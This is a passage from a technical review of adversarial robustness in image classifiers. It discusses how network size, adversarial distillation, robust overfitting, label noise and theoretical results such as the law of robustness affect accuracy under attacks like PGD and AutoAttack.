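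If the vision transformer (ViT) was one of Shen's larger models, a disadvantage of transformers under this kind of training would have looked like a disadvantage of size. But Liu and colleagues' recipe may not have suited transformers. With ordinary training, their ViT reached only 86.7% clean accuracy, about 9 points below their ResNet. On ImageNet, a ViT was more accurate than a ResNet against the combined attacks (24.8% versus 20.1%).

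Design details can matter more than size even within one model family. Reducing PVTv2's patch size from 4 pixels to 1 raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.2% to 46.6% but cut its accuracy under the ℓ1 attack from 46.1% to 24.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that smaller patches make a transformer behave more like a convolutional network, because each pixel interacts more with its close neighbours.

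### Images that only larger networks learn

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) provide the strongest evidence against the feature explanation. They found thousands of CIFAR-10 training images that small networks never learned to classify robustly but larger ones sometimes did. This suggests that small networks miss robust features that larger networks can use.

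Lee and Chung compared four networks, training each in six ways: plain adversarial training, TRADES, and adversarial distillation from four different robust teachers. In adversarial distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher's probabilities while under attack. They used ten random seeds for each method, which gave 60 trained versions of each network. For each version, they chose the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy and attacked it on all 50,000 training pictures with 10-step PGD at 8/255.

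The table shows how many pictures all 60 versions got wrong under attack, how many all 60 got right, and how many gave mixed results. The mixed column was calculated by subtraction.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | All 60 wrong | All 60 right | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 2.3 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 21,636 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 22,884 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 28,693 |
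| WRN-34-10 | 46.2 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 32,044 |

At least 7,420 pictures were misclassified by every MobileNet-V2 but classified correctly by at least one WRN-34-10. On CIFAR-100, all ten plainly trained versions of MobileNet-V2 got the same 22,184 pictures wrong, compared with 2,668 for WRN-34-10. The difficulty also depends on the attack budget. On CIFAR-10, all 60 versions of ResNet-18 got the same 38 pictures wrong at 2/255 and the same 7,865 wrong at 10/255, so most of these pictures are hard because of the attack rather than wrong labels.

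However, the number of images that every version of a network classified correctly does not rise steadily with network size, and is lowest for WRN-34-10. Results for the larger networks varied more between training methods and seeds. The four networks also come from different families, although the two WideResNets differ only in depth.

A more serious limitation is that these are training pictures, and a larger network may memorize more of them without learning anything that helps with new ones. Lee and Chung tested for this in ResNet-18 by giving random labels to the pictures it had never learned. The network eventually fitted nearly all of them, and its robust test accuracy followed almost the same course as with the correct labels. Giving random labels to an equal number of consistently learned pictures did much more harm. ResNet-18 therefore seems to learn little from the difficult pictures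 that helps with new ones. Repeating the test with WRN-34-10 would show whether the larger network learns more from them or just memorizes them sooner.

### Why a robust teacher can harm a small student

Lee and Chung's main aim was to explain why distillation from a highly robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. Their explanation bears directly on Shen's advice to distill large networks into small ones. They analyse a two-class problem in which some pictures carry a robust feature that the student can learn, and others carry a robust feature that it cannot represent. Let *p*ₛ be the probability that the student gives to the correct label under attack, and *p*ₜ the probability that the teacher gives to it on the clean picture. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score for the correct label is then

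$$p_S-p_T$$

The student starts near *p*ₛ = 0.5 on a picture whose robust feature it cannot represent. If the teacher's probability is also near 0.5, the gradient is close to zero and the student learns nothing from that picture. If the teacher's probability is near 1, the gradient is close to −0.5, which keeps pushing the student towards a confident answer. The student can become confident only by memorizing noise specific to that picture, and an attacker can use this noise to overpower the robust feature that the student did learn. In the model, the student's robust test error then stays near 50%, the rate for random guessing.

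The theory assumes that the student cannot represent some robust features, so it does not prove that real small networks have this limitation, but experiments with real teachers support its prediction about confidence. The table shows ResNet-18 students trained at 8/255. Entropy measures the teacher's uncertainty on the pictures that ResNet-18 never learned, and an even guess among ten classes has an entropy of 2.3.

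| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Teacher's entropy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 1.906 | 55.47% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 1.582 | 53.48% |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 0.872 | 44.39% |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 0.198 | 41.85% |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. The teacher's size did not determine the ranking, since the smallest of the four produced the worst student and WRN-70-16 produced the second best. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, where ResNet-18 could learn nearly every picture, all four students were within 2 points of each other.

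Lee and Chung also compared a confident and an uncertain teacher using five distillation methods. Students of the confident teacher lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training, while students of the uncertain teacher lost 0.5. Final accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 40.7% with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the uncertain one. Distillation can therefore work well for a small network, but choosing the most robust teacher can make the student less robust. The uncertain teacher, a WRN-34-20, reached 57.7%, so even the more successful students were less robust than the large network they learned from.

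### What attention maps can show

Researchers often use heat maps to study which features a network relies on. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect the output, while a transformer's attention map shows how much weight each image patch receives when the network processes another patch. These maps can show that a network is using the background or, in Carletti and colleagues' experiment, a coloured frame.

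Maps of the parts of an image that a network uses cannot show whether a feature is robust. A dog's outline and a faint, easily reversed texture in its fur occupy the same part of the image, so two networks could have almost identical maps and very different robustness. Ilyas and colleagues write that methods designed to make explanations easier for people to read can also hide predictive features that the network uses. If the maps of a large and a small network differ, the networks use different parts of the image, but researchers have to measure their reliance on non-robust features separately.

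### An experiment that would isolate size

A direct test would train one family of networks, such as WRN-34 at widths 1, 2, 5 and 10, on the same data and with the same attack, tuning λ for each width. Training at least five networks per width from different random starting weights would reduce the influence of chance, and keeping each network's best checkpoint would reduce the influence of robust overfitting.

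Crawford and colleagues' method could then measure the perturbation needed to exploit shared features. The attack follows the gradients of four networks and records the smallest change that fools the fifth. If wider networks rely on more fragile features, this change should shrink as width increases. However, Lee and Chung's larger networks varied more between runs, and this alone might make attacks transfer less well between wide networks. The experiment should therefore also use one fixed set of reference networks for every width.

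Researchers could use the relabelling experiment as a second measure. They would attack the adversarially trained networks of each width with the same budget, keep the same number of successful attacks for each width, and train identical new networks on the relabelled pictures. Higher accuracy on clean test pictures would mean that the attacks had changed more predictive features.

Researchers should take both measurements before and after adversarial training. If wider networks rely more on fragile features only before adversarial training, that difference cannot explain why they are less robust afterwards. For the explanation to hold, the difference must remain after training and be larger in the cases where the wider network is less robust.

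## Overfitting to the training attacks

A network can memorize attacked training images without learning anything that helps with new ones, as ResNet-18 did in Lee and Chung's random-label test. This kind of memorization probably causes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in adversarial training. Very small networks show little of it, while medium-sized and large ones lose several percentage points of robust accuracy. A comparison at the end of training can therefore favour a smaller network even when the larger one had higher peak robust accuracy.

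### Early stopping

In ordinary training, people often train for as long as they can, because test accuracy rarely falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this is harmful in adversarial training. They trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), using plain adversarial training with 10-step PGD at 8/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and was divided by 10 at epochs 100 and 150.

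Robust accuracy on the test pictures peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though accuracy on the attacked training pictures kept rising. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own training curves. Rice and colleagues also found that robust accuracy fell by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100, 6.6 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 22.8 on ImageNet, where they continued training a published network.

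The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that was most robust on pictures set aside for the purpose. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 such pictures to pick a version of ResNet-18 that had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. The best version at any point in training had 53.3%, so choosing without the test set lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

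Early stopping also made plain adversarial training about as robust as TRADES. Under the same 20-step PGD attack, the early-stopped WRN-28-10 reached 57.7% accuracy, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. On their own, penalties on large weights and two kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping, and smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the overfitting.

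### Double descent

As an ordinarily trained network gets larger, its test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The error tends to peak at about the size where the network can just fit all its training data. Theorists can derive this pattern exactly for some simple models.

Rice and colleagues found double descent in adversarial training when they varied the width of WRN-28. Robust error at the end of training peaked around width 5 and fell steadily at larger widths. They give exact figures for widths 10 and 20 and plot the rest. The robust error of the width-10 network described above rose 8.2 points between its best checkpoint and the end of training. The width-20 network's rose only 7.0 points, from 41.8% to 48.8%, and it was more robust than the width-10 network at both times.

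The peak came earlier than it would in ordinary training, since a width-5 network is still far too small to fit all the attacked training pictures. On the rising part of the curve, up to about width 5, larger networks did worse at the end of training, but this trend turned round by widths 10 and 20. The best version of each network during training showed no such peak, and its robust accuracy kept improving with width, so early stopping would have removed the larger networks' disadvantage.

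The peak also depends on the network's activation function, the function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) repeated the width experiment with ReLU and with SiLU, a smooth alternative. ReLU networks showed double descent, but SiLU networks kept improving with width. At the end of training, a SiLU network of width 4 was as robust as a ReLU network of width 15, though at large widths the two were about equally robust.

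Singla and colleagues attribute the difference to SiLU's low curvature, which seems to make attacked training images harder to memorize. In ResNet-18, robust accuracy on the training images ended at 82.5% with ReLU and 56.2% with SiLU, while robust accuracy on test images was almost the same (49.3% and 48.9%).

### Losses in small and large networks

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) report the best and final robustness of four networks of very different sizes. They trained each for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and chose the best version using 1,000 held-out images. The accuracies below were measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

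| Training | Network | Parameters (millions) | Best version | End of training | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | MobileNetV2 | 2.3 | 46.01% | 45.27% | 0.74 |
| Plain | ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 47.51% | 42.31% | 5.20 |
| Plain | VGG-16 | 14.7 | 44.19% | 39.66% | 4.53 |
| Plain | WRN-34-10 | 46.2 | 51.94% | 45.87% | 6.07 |
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 48.09% | 46.40% | 1.69 |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 46.2 | 52.76% | 45.62% | 7.14 |

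Two rankings reverse between the best version and the end of training. With plain adversarial training, ResNet-18 goes from 1.5 points ahead of MobileNetV2, a network about a fifth of its size, to 3 points behind. With TRADES, WRN-34-10 goes from 4.7 points ahead of ResNet-18 to 0.8 points behind. That final gap could be due to chance, but the 5.5-point swing probably isn't.

The choice of attack also affects the comparison. At the end of plain training, MobileNetV2 beats WRN-34-10 by 2.1 points under 20-step PGD but trails it by 0.6 under AutoAttack. Testing only the final networks, and only with PGD, would make MobileNetV2 look clearly more robust, even though it has a twentieth of the parameters. Shen's result could have arisen this way, but Shen does not state in the abstract which versions of the networks were tested.

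The loss does not keep growing with size. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) reports losses under AutoAttack of 5.9 points for ResNet-18, 7.0 for WRN-28-5 and 6.3 for WRN-34-10, which has about five times as many parameters as WRN-28-5. These figures and the results for widths 10 and 20 suggest that overfitting is mild in very small networks, worst in medium-sized ones and slightly less severe in the largest. The evidence for the decline in the largest networks is thin because it rests on two comparisons, one of which is between networks that differ in depth as well as width.

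The length of training also affects the ranking. Rice and colleagues trained networks with TRADES on its usual 100-epoch schedule and on their own 200-epoch schedule. The wide network overfitted under both, but ResNet-18 overfitted only under the longer one. Dong and colleagues trained WRN-28 networks for far longer than usual at a fixed learning rate. Robust error fell throughout for a small network, but fell and then rose for a medium-sized one. For the largest, WRN-28-5, it also fell and then rose, but began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs.

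### A game between trainer and attacker

Wang and colleagues explain robust overfitting by treating adversarial training as a game between the attacker and the trainer. A drop in the learning rate upsets the balance between them, in these steps:

1. While the learning rate is high, the attacker can add a non-robust "cat" feature to a training picture of a dog, and the network answers "cat". The trainer's updates are too coarse to correct many such cases one by one, so robust accuracy stays roughly level.
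2. When the learning rate drops, the trainer can make finer adjustments to the decision boundary around individual pictures. It can now get the network to label the attacked dog correctly.
3. The network does this partly by memorizing the wrong meaning for the added feature, which it now treats as evidence for "dog".
4. At test time, an attacker who wants to fool the network on a picture of a cat can strengthen this same "cat" feature, and the network answers "dog". Wang and colleagues argue that such a feature is easier to find than one from another class, because the attack starts from a real cat.

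They tested the account on ResNet-18. Robust overfitting did not occur while they kept the learning rate at 0.1, but it began soon after they lowered the rate, no matter when they did so. Larger drops caused more overfitting. To check for memorization, they collected attacked training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60 and showed them to later versions of the network. The later versions classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly without a drop in the learning rate, but most of them after a drop.

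The fourth step implies a particular pattern of mistakes. If the network often mistook attacked dogs for cats in training before the drop, it should more often mistake attacked cats for dogs in testing afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation, which grew stronger as overfitting continued, and found that mistakes in the two directions became about equally common. The two findings are not independent evidence, because mistakes that start lopsided and become symmetrical tend to produce the correlation by themselves. Both findings are still more specific than a general claim that the network memorizes its training data.

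Another test gives weaker support. Wang and colleagues attacked test images using late versions of the network, then gave the images that fooled those versions to the version from epoch 60. As overfitting worsened, the earlier version agreed less and less with the wrong answers. They conclude that the attacks could now succeed without features of the wrong class. But the attacks could also have exploited quirks of the late versions that the earlier one did not share.

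Overfitting may depend on how low the learning rate is rather than on the drop itself. Dong and colleagues saw overfitting at a fixed learning rate, and Rice and colleagues saw it before the first drop on SVHN, where training began at 0.01 instead of 0.1. Both results fit the idea that memorization becomes possible once the learning rate is low enough. Wang and colleagues also saw overfitting with schedules that lower the rate gradually.

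None of these tests varied the size of the network. Wang and colleagues expect larger networks to overfit more because they can memorize more, which agrees with their results for MobileNetV2, ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10. But this does not obviously explain why a network of width 20 should lose less robustness than one of width 10.

### Label noise and shared features

Dong and colleagues instead attribute the overfitting to the labels. An attack that makes a dog look slightly more like a cat changes how likely "dog" is to be the right answer, but the trainer keeps the original label with full confidence. Suppose "dog" is right for only 90% of pictures that look like the attacked one. Labelling them all "dog" then has much the same effect as mislabelling 10% of them. Training on wrong labels is a well-known cause of overfitting and double descent.

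They prove a lower limit on the share of wrong labels, *p*ₑ, for an attack that lowers the true probability of the assigned label:

$$p_e\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here *q* is the average probability that the assigned label is right for a clean picture, *N* is the number of pictures, and the result holds with probability 1 − δ. The true probability changes at a rate of at most *L* as the picture changes, and σ*ₘ* and σ*_M* are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability. For small budgets, the limit rises with the budget and with how ambiguous the pictures are.

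The theorem only weakly supports the account. It makes the strong assumption that the true probability curves upwards in every direction around every picture. Also, most CIFAR-10 pictures are unambiguous, so *q* is close to 1 and the first term almost disappears. The limit can then fall below zero, where it is uninformative.

The experiments by Dong and colleagues are more persuasive. They attacked a set of training pictures once, kept the original labels, and trained a new network on the altered pictures in the ordinary way. With an attack budget of 16/255, the network clearly overfitted, although the attacks did not adapt to it during training. Random noise did not cause this overfitting, even at a strength of 80/255. Overfitting in adversarial training also weakened when they used smaller attack budgets or only pictures that several networks classified with confidence.

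They then replaced the labels with the probabilities given by a previously trained robust network, adjusted to match its real accuracy. This cut the loss of robustness under AutoAttack to 0.25 points for ResNet-18, 0.37 for WRN-28-5 and 0.46 for WRN-34-10. The result does not settle which account is right, because softer labels would also make the trainer less likely to memorize the wrong meaning for a feature.

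Each account explains some of the evidence better than the other. Wang and colleagues found that overfitting increased with the perturbation budget used in training up to about 10/255, then decreased. They suggest it decreased because a very strong attacker can keep up with the trainer even after the learning rate drops. If label noise were the only cause, overfitting should have kept growing with the budget. However, label noise better explains why medium-sized networks do worst, since double descent is common in ordinary training with noisy labels. Dong and colleagues suggest that a larger network may help by reducing the variation that this noise causes.

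Another explanation is that the network abandons features that several classes share. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) gives the example of wheels, which help distinguish cars and trucks from animals but also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. Late in training, the network can lower its loss further by relying less on wheels, but this makes it less robust on new pictures. The paper's ResNet-18 used shared features most around epoch 108, when it performed best, and much less by epoch 200. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several more explanations, including limits on what networks can represent, so the cause remains unsettled.

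### How remedies and extra data affect the ranking

When a remedy prevents most of the overfitting, the larger network stays more robust than the smaller one to the end of training. Wang and colleagues compared several remedies on ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10. Weight averaging uses a running average of the network's weights over recent training steps, and CutMix pastes part of one training picture into another. ReBAT, their own method, combines weight averaging with a much smaller drop in the learning rate and a penalty when the network's predictions differ from those of the averaged network. The last column was calculated from the AutoAttack accuracies.

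| Method | ResNet-18, best → end | WRN-34-10, best → end | Lead of WRN-34-10 (points), best → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 49.89% → 43.83% | 52.65% → 46.34% | 2.76 → 2.51 |
| Weight averaging and CutMix | 49.67% → 49.59% | 55.11% → 53.60% | 5.44 → 4.01 |
| Weight averaging and distillation | 49.82% → 49.37% | 53.59% → 53.55% | 3.77 → 4.18 |
| ReBAT | 51.13% → 51.22% | 54.78% → 54.80% | 3.65 → 3.58 |

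Weight averaging alone raised the best accuracy of both networks but did not stop the decline, because the average eventually includes the overfitted weights. With CutMix, ResNet-18 stopped overfitting but WRN-34-10 still lost 1.5 points, so a larger network may need a stronger remedy. WRN-34-10 was ahead throughout in each of these cases, and it had a similar lead under plain adversarial training (4.4 points when both networks were at their best and 3.6 at the end). Of the methods compared here, only TRADES reversed the order of the two networks.

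Extra data also reduces overfitting. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 pictures, labelled by an ordinary classifier, to the training of ResNet-18. Robust accuracy at the best point in training rose from 53.3% to 59.8% and did not steadily decline afterwards. It still varied by almost 10 points from one epoch to the next, so choosing a good checkpoint remained important. An earlier study had reached 61.5% with similar data and a larger network, a WideResNet. The larger network's lead was therefore 1.7 points, compared with 3.5 without the extra pictures, but the studies used different training recipes.

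*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) supports the view that a lack of data is the main problem. Its networks are built so that their output cannot change by more than their input does. After 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, they fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, even under perturbation, but did much worse on test images. The networks therefore had enough capacity for the existing training set. According to the paper, larger networks should help once there is far more data.

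Results from training on generated images agree with this. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the most robust network was also very large, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples. In the same study, a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters beat an earlier WRN-70-16 with 267 million by about one point, using the same amount of training computation. That comparison concerns how best to spend a fixed amount of computation, and does not show that the larger network had overfitted.

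### The conflict over widths 5 and 10

Wu and colleagues found networks of width 5 slightly more robust than those of width 10 at the usual regularization weight. Rice and colleagues found the wider networks more robust, both for the best versions and at the end of training. Because their result held at both points, robust overfitting cannot explain the conflict as just a difference between early and late versions.

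Depth is unlikely to explain it either. Wu and colleagues used 34 layers, while Rice and colleagues used 28. At the same width, the deeper networks have about 25% more parameters. If the parameter count determined where final error peaks, a peak at width 5 for 28 layers would move to about width 4.5 for 34 layers, and width 10 would still be well past it.

The learning-rate schedules differ more. Rice and colleagues trained for 50 epochs at 0.01 and another 50 at 0.001. Wu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and, to limit overfitting, halved the rate after every epoch from the 75th on, so it fell below 0.001 within seven epochs. A network can memorize less in so little time at a low but still useful rate, so it might have to be wider before overfitting peaks. That could move the peak from width 5 towards width 10, but neither group tested this.

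Despite this schedule, the plainly trained networks of Wu and colleagues look more like overfitted networks than early-stopped ones. Their WRN-34-10 kept 50.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while the same design in Wang and colleagues' experiments peaked at 56.6% and ended training at 48.5%. Other settings, such as the penalty on large weights, could also explain the 50.1% figure.

For TRADES, the conflict remains even when networks are compared at their points of highest robust accuracy. In one such plot from Wu and colleagues, which used the original TRADES schedule, width 5 was still ahead. This favours their explanation that the usual regularization weight is too low for wide networks, although the margin was small and the order changed under other attacks. Training WRN-34 at several widths under both schedules, and recording AutoAttack accuracy throughout, would show how much of the difference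 comes from overfitting.

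## Theory of having too many parameters for the data

A network with more parameters than training samples can fit both the pattern in its data and the noise. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) proves that in a simple kind of network, extra parameters can raise the error under attack even after adversarial training. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that a network needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. The two results are compatible because the second applies only to networks that fit their training data very closely, and fitting it that closely may be a mistake.

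### The random features model

Hassani and Javanmard study a network with one hidden layer of *N* units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\theta_\ell\,\sigma\big(\langle w_\ell,x\rangle\big)$$

The first-layer weight vectors *w*ₗ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the *N* output weights θₗ, so *N* is the number of parameters. The activation σ is a ReLU shifted down slightly so that its average output is zero. The network cannot learn features, only how to combine random ones. Its advantage over a linear model is that *N* can change while the input dimension *d* stays the same.

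The data follow a linear rule with noise:

$$y=\langle\beta,x\rangle+\xi$$

The input *x* has *d* independent standard normal entries, β is a fixed vector of length 1, and the noise ξ has variance τ². The network predicts a number rather than a class. An attacker may move *x* by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. The risk is the average squared error on new inputs after the worst such move. Adversarial training minimizes the same quantity on *n* training samples, with no early stopping.

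Hassani and Javanmard let *N*, *n* and *d* grow together, with the ratios between them fixed. They prove that the risk then converges to a definite number, which they compute by solving an optimization problem in five variables. The full formula is long, but its structure is simple. The network has nearly the same slope *g* at almost every input, so an attack adds ε*g* to the size of the error. If *s* is the standard deviation of the error on clean inputs, then

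$$\text{risk}=s^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;s\,\epsilon g+(\epsilon g)^2$$

With *s* = 1 and ε*g* = 0.5, the risk is about 2.05, roughly twice the clean error of 1.

### How the risk changes with size

The table shows where the risk is lowest when there are three samples per input dimension (*n*/*d* = 3).

| Label noise τ² | Budget ε | *N*/*n* with the lowest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost zero | As large as possible |
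| 0.5 | Small, up to 0.05 | Finite, above 1 |
| 0 | Small, up to 0.5 | Finite, above 1 |
| All levels tested | 1 or more | Close to 0 |

With almost no adversary, the risk shows double descent, with a peak at *N*/*n* = 1. As the adversary gets stronger, the peak moves to a larger *N*/*n*. When ε is 1 or more, the risk rises to its peak and then falls, but never gets back down to 1 + τ², the risk of a network that always predicts zero.

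Hassani and Javanmard checked the formula by training networks with gradient descent at *d* = 100, *n* = 300 and τ² = 0.5. They averaged each point over repeated trials (20 according to the text, 100 according to the caption). The results closely matched the theory, even though the theory describes the limit of infinite size. Extra parameters clearly hurt at ε = 1 and ε = 2.

Those budgets are very large for this problem. Moving *x* by 1 along β changes the correct answer by 1, which is as much as the answer typically varies between inputs. For a linear predictor, the risk formula implies that always predicting zero is best once ε exceeds

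$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2(1+\tau^2)}}$$

This is about 1.02 at τ² = 0.5. At ε = 2, the smallest networks therefore do best largely because the attacker can wipe out the signal. An attack of 8/255 on a photograph does not wipe out the signal in this way.

The results for weak attacks are more relevant to images. At ε = 0.1 and one of the noise levels tested, the risk rose with *N*/*n* over the whole plotted range when there were 100 or 1,000 samples per dimension. At another noise level, the risk was lowest at an *N*/*n* below 1 whenever there were at least 10 samples per dimension. But this setup favors small networks because the true rule is linear. At *n*/*d* = 100, a network with *N*/*n* = 0.1 has ten random features per input dimension. By Hassani and Javanmard's formula, those features can represent all but about 4% of the signal's variance, so adding more can do little except help the network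 fit noise.

### Why fitting attacked data can raise the risk

On a training sample, the attacked error is the ordinary error plus ε*g*. A network with few parameters can reduce the ordinary error only by approximating the true rule. A network with many parameters can also combine its features to match the noise in individual labels. Matching the noise makes the network steeper, which raises ε*g*, but this still lowers the attacked error during training as long as the ordinary error on the training samples falls by more.

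New samples have different noise, so the reduction in error disappears while the extra slope remains. Training can always set every output weight to zero, so the trained network must do at least as well as this zero network on the attacked training samples. When it does worse on attacked new samples, the difference can only come from overfitting.

Very large networks avoid this problem in ordinary training because they spread the fitted noise thinly over many features, so it barely affects the prediction on a typical new input. But an attacker can perturb an input in the direction in which these small contributions add up.

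The risk can have a minimum at a finite size even when the labels contain no noise, because random features cannot represent the linear rule exactly and the part they miss acts like noise. At *d* = 100, the missed part accounts for about 14% of the signal's variance with 300 features and about 1% with 3,000.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke consider any family of functions with *N* adjustable parameters, including deep networks. Suppose that a function's mean squared error on *n* noisy training samples is below the noise level τ² by some margin γ. They prove that, with high probability, its Lipschitz constant satisfies

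$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}}\right)$$

Ω̃ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The Lipschitz constant is the function's steepest slope, with distances measured in the Euclidean norm and inputs scaled to a length of about 1. The theorem also requires weights of moderate size and data that satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a limited slope takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property.

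The idea of the proof is easiest to see with random labels of +1 and −1:

1. A function with Lipschitz constant *L* cannot equal +1 on a large share of the inputs and −1 on another large share. By isoperimetry, at least one of the two shares is no larger than about exp(−*d*/*L*²).
2. The chance that one fixed function fits all *n* random labels is therefore at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²).
3. A family with *N* parameters contains roughly *e*ᴺ functions that differ noticeably, ignoring logarithmic factors.
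4. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if *N* is at least about *nd*/*L*², which means that *L* is at least about √(*nd*/*N*).

In the simulation with *d* = 100 and *n* = 300, Hassani and Javanmard's inputs have a length of about √*d* = 10 instead of 1. This makes the bound 10 times smaller on their scale, or √(*n*/*N*).

| Parameters *N* | *N*/*n* | Bound for inputs of length 1 | Bound on Hassani and Javanmard's scale |
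|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |

A network with 300 parameters that fits the noisy labels must have a slope of order 1 somewhere, so an attack with ε = 1 could change its output there by about as much as the correct answer varies. Increasing the number of parameters to 30,000 means the network can fit the labels with a maximum slope ten times smaller. These estimates omit the proof's large constants, so only the trend is reliable.

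For CIFAR-10, *nd* is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The bound is about 1.8 for WRN-34-10, which has 46 million parameters, and roughly twice that at half the width. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption about the data. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to data with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. The original bound still holds if the parameters do not outnumber the samples by too much. Beyond that, the guaranteed bound is only of order *n*√*d*/*N*, which falls to 1 at about 2.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption for bounded data, which leaves a bound of order √(*n*/*N*) that falls to 1 at 50,000 parameters.

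Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust ImageNet networks may need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but stress that this is speculative. They guess the data's effective dimension, which is lower than the number of pixel values, and count 14 million images. Most robustness experiments use the thousand-class version of ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images. Using that count would lower the estimate about tenfold.

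Von Berg and colleagues prove a similar law for classifiers, using the average distance to the decision boundary instead of the Lipschitz constant. They show that fitting the labels closely while keeping that distance large also requires about *nd* parameters.

### Why the two results are compatible

The law does not apply to a network that leaves its training error at or above the noise level. A small network can therefore be smooth if it fits the data loosely. For example, a network that always predicts zero has no slope. Hassani and Javanmard make the same point about their results. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for a large network, and cite early-stopping experiments by Rice and colleagues as support.

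A smooth fit also does not guarantee good predictions. To show that their bound is nearly the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke construct a function that stores every training input and places a smooth bump around it, with the label as the bump's height. The function needs about *nd* parameters, fits every label exactly and has a small Lipschitz constant. But each bump has a radius of 1, and random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are about 1.4 apart. The function therefore predicts zero for almost every new input, even though it is as smooth as the law allows.

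*Does Order Matter* gives a lower bound on the gap between attacked error on new samples and on training samples. For a network with Lipschitz constant *L* that fits its noisy training labels exactly, the gap is at least τ² − (*L*ε)². If τ² = 0.5 and *L*ε = 0.3, the gap is at least 0.41. This gap is not necessarily harmful, since no predictor can have an error below τ² on new noisy labels, but it makes low attacked training error weak evidence of robustness.

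Having enough parameters does not guarantee a smooth network either. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) analyses two simplified models after ordinary training, measuring sensitivity as the size of the gradient at a new input times the input's length. For random features with common activations such as tanh, it proves that sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of *n*, the number of training examples, however many features there are. The proof requires high-dimensional data, with *n* well below *d*^1.5, where *d* is the input dimension.

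The other model is the neural tangent kernel, in which the weights barely change during training. With an activation that gives the same output for *x* and −*x*, its sensitivity falls with size as √(*nd*/*N*), which matches the law. Some of the harm that Hassani and Javanmard found may therefore come from freezing the first layer, although they studied adversarial training and used a different activation.

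### The extra data that robustness requires

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar et al., 2018) shows that a dataset can be large enough for ordinary training but too small for robust training. In its main model, the two classes are Gaussian clouds in *d* dimensions, centred at θ and −θ, where θ has length √*d*. The standard deviation in each direction is of order *d*^¼.

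One sample is enough to classify 99% of clean inputs correctly, using a linear classifier whose weight vector points towards that sample. If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε, averaging about ε²√*d* samples gives a classifier with at most 1% robust error. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that with fewer than about ε²√*d*/log *d* samples, every learning method has an expected robust error close to 50%. If ε is fixed, robust classification requires about √*d* times as much data as clean classification, ignoring constants and the logarithm, and √*d* is about 55 at CIFAR-10's dimension.

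The gap depends on the data. In a second model, the coordinates are all +1 or −1, much like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more samples to be robust, but rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes the attacker's changes, so one sample is enough.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment, a WideResNet correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with much less training data than robust accuracy did.

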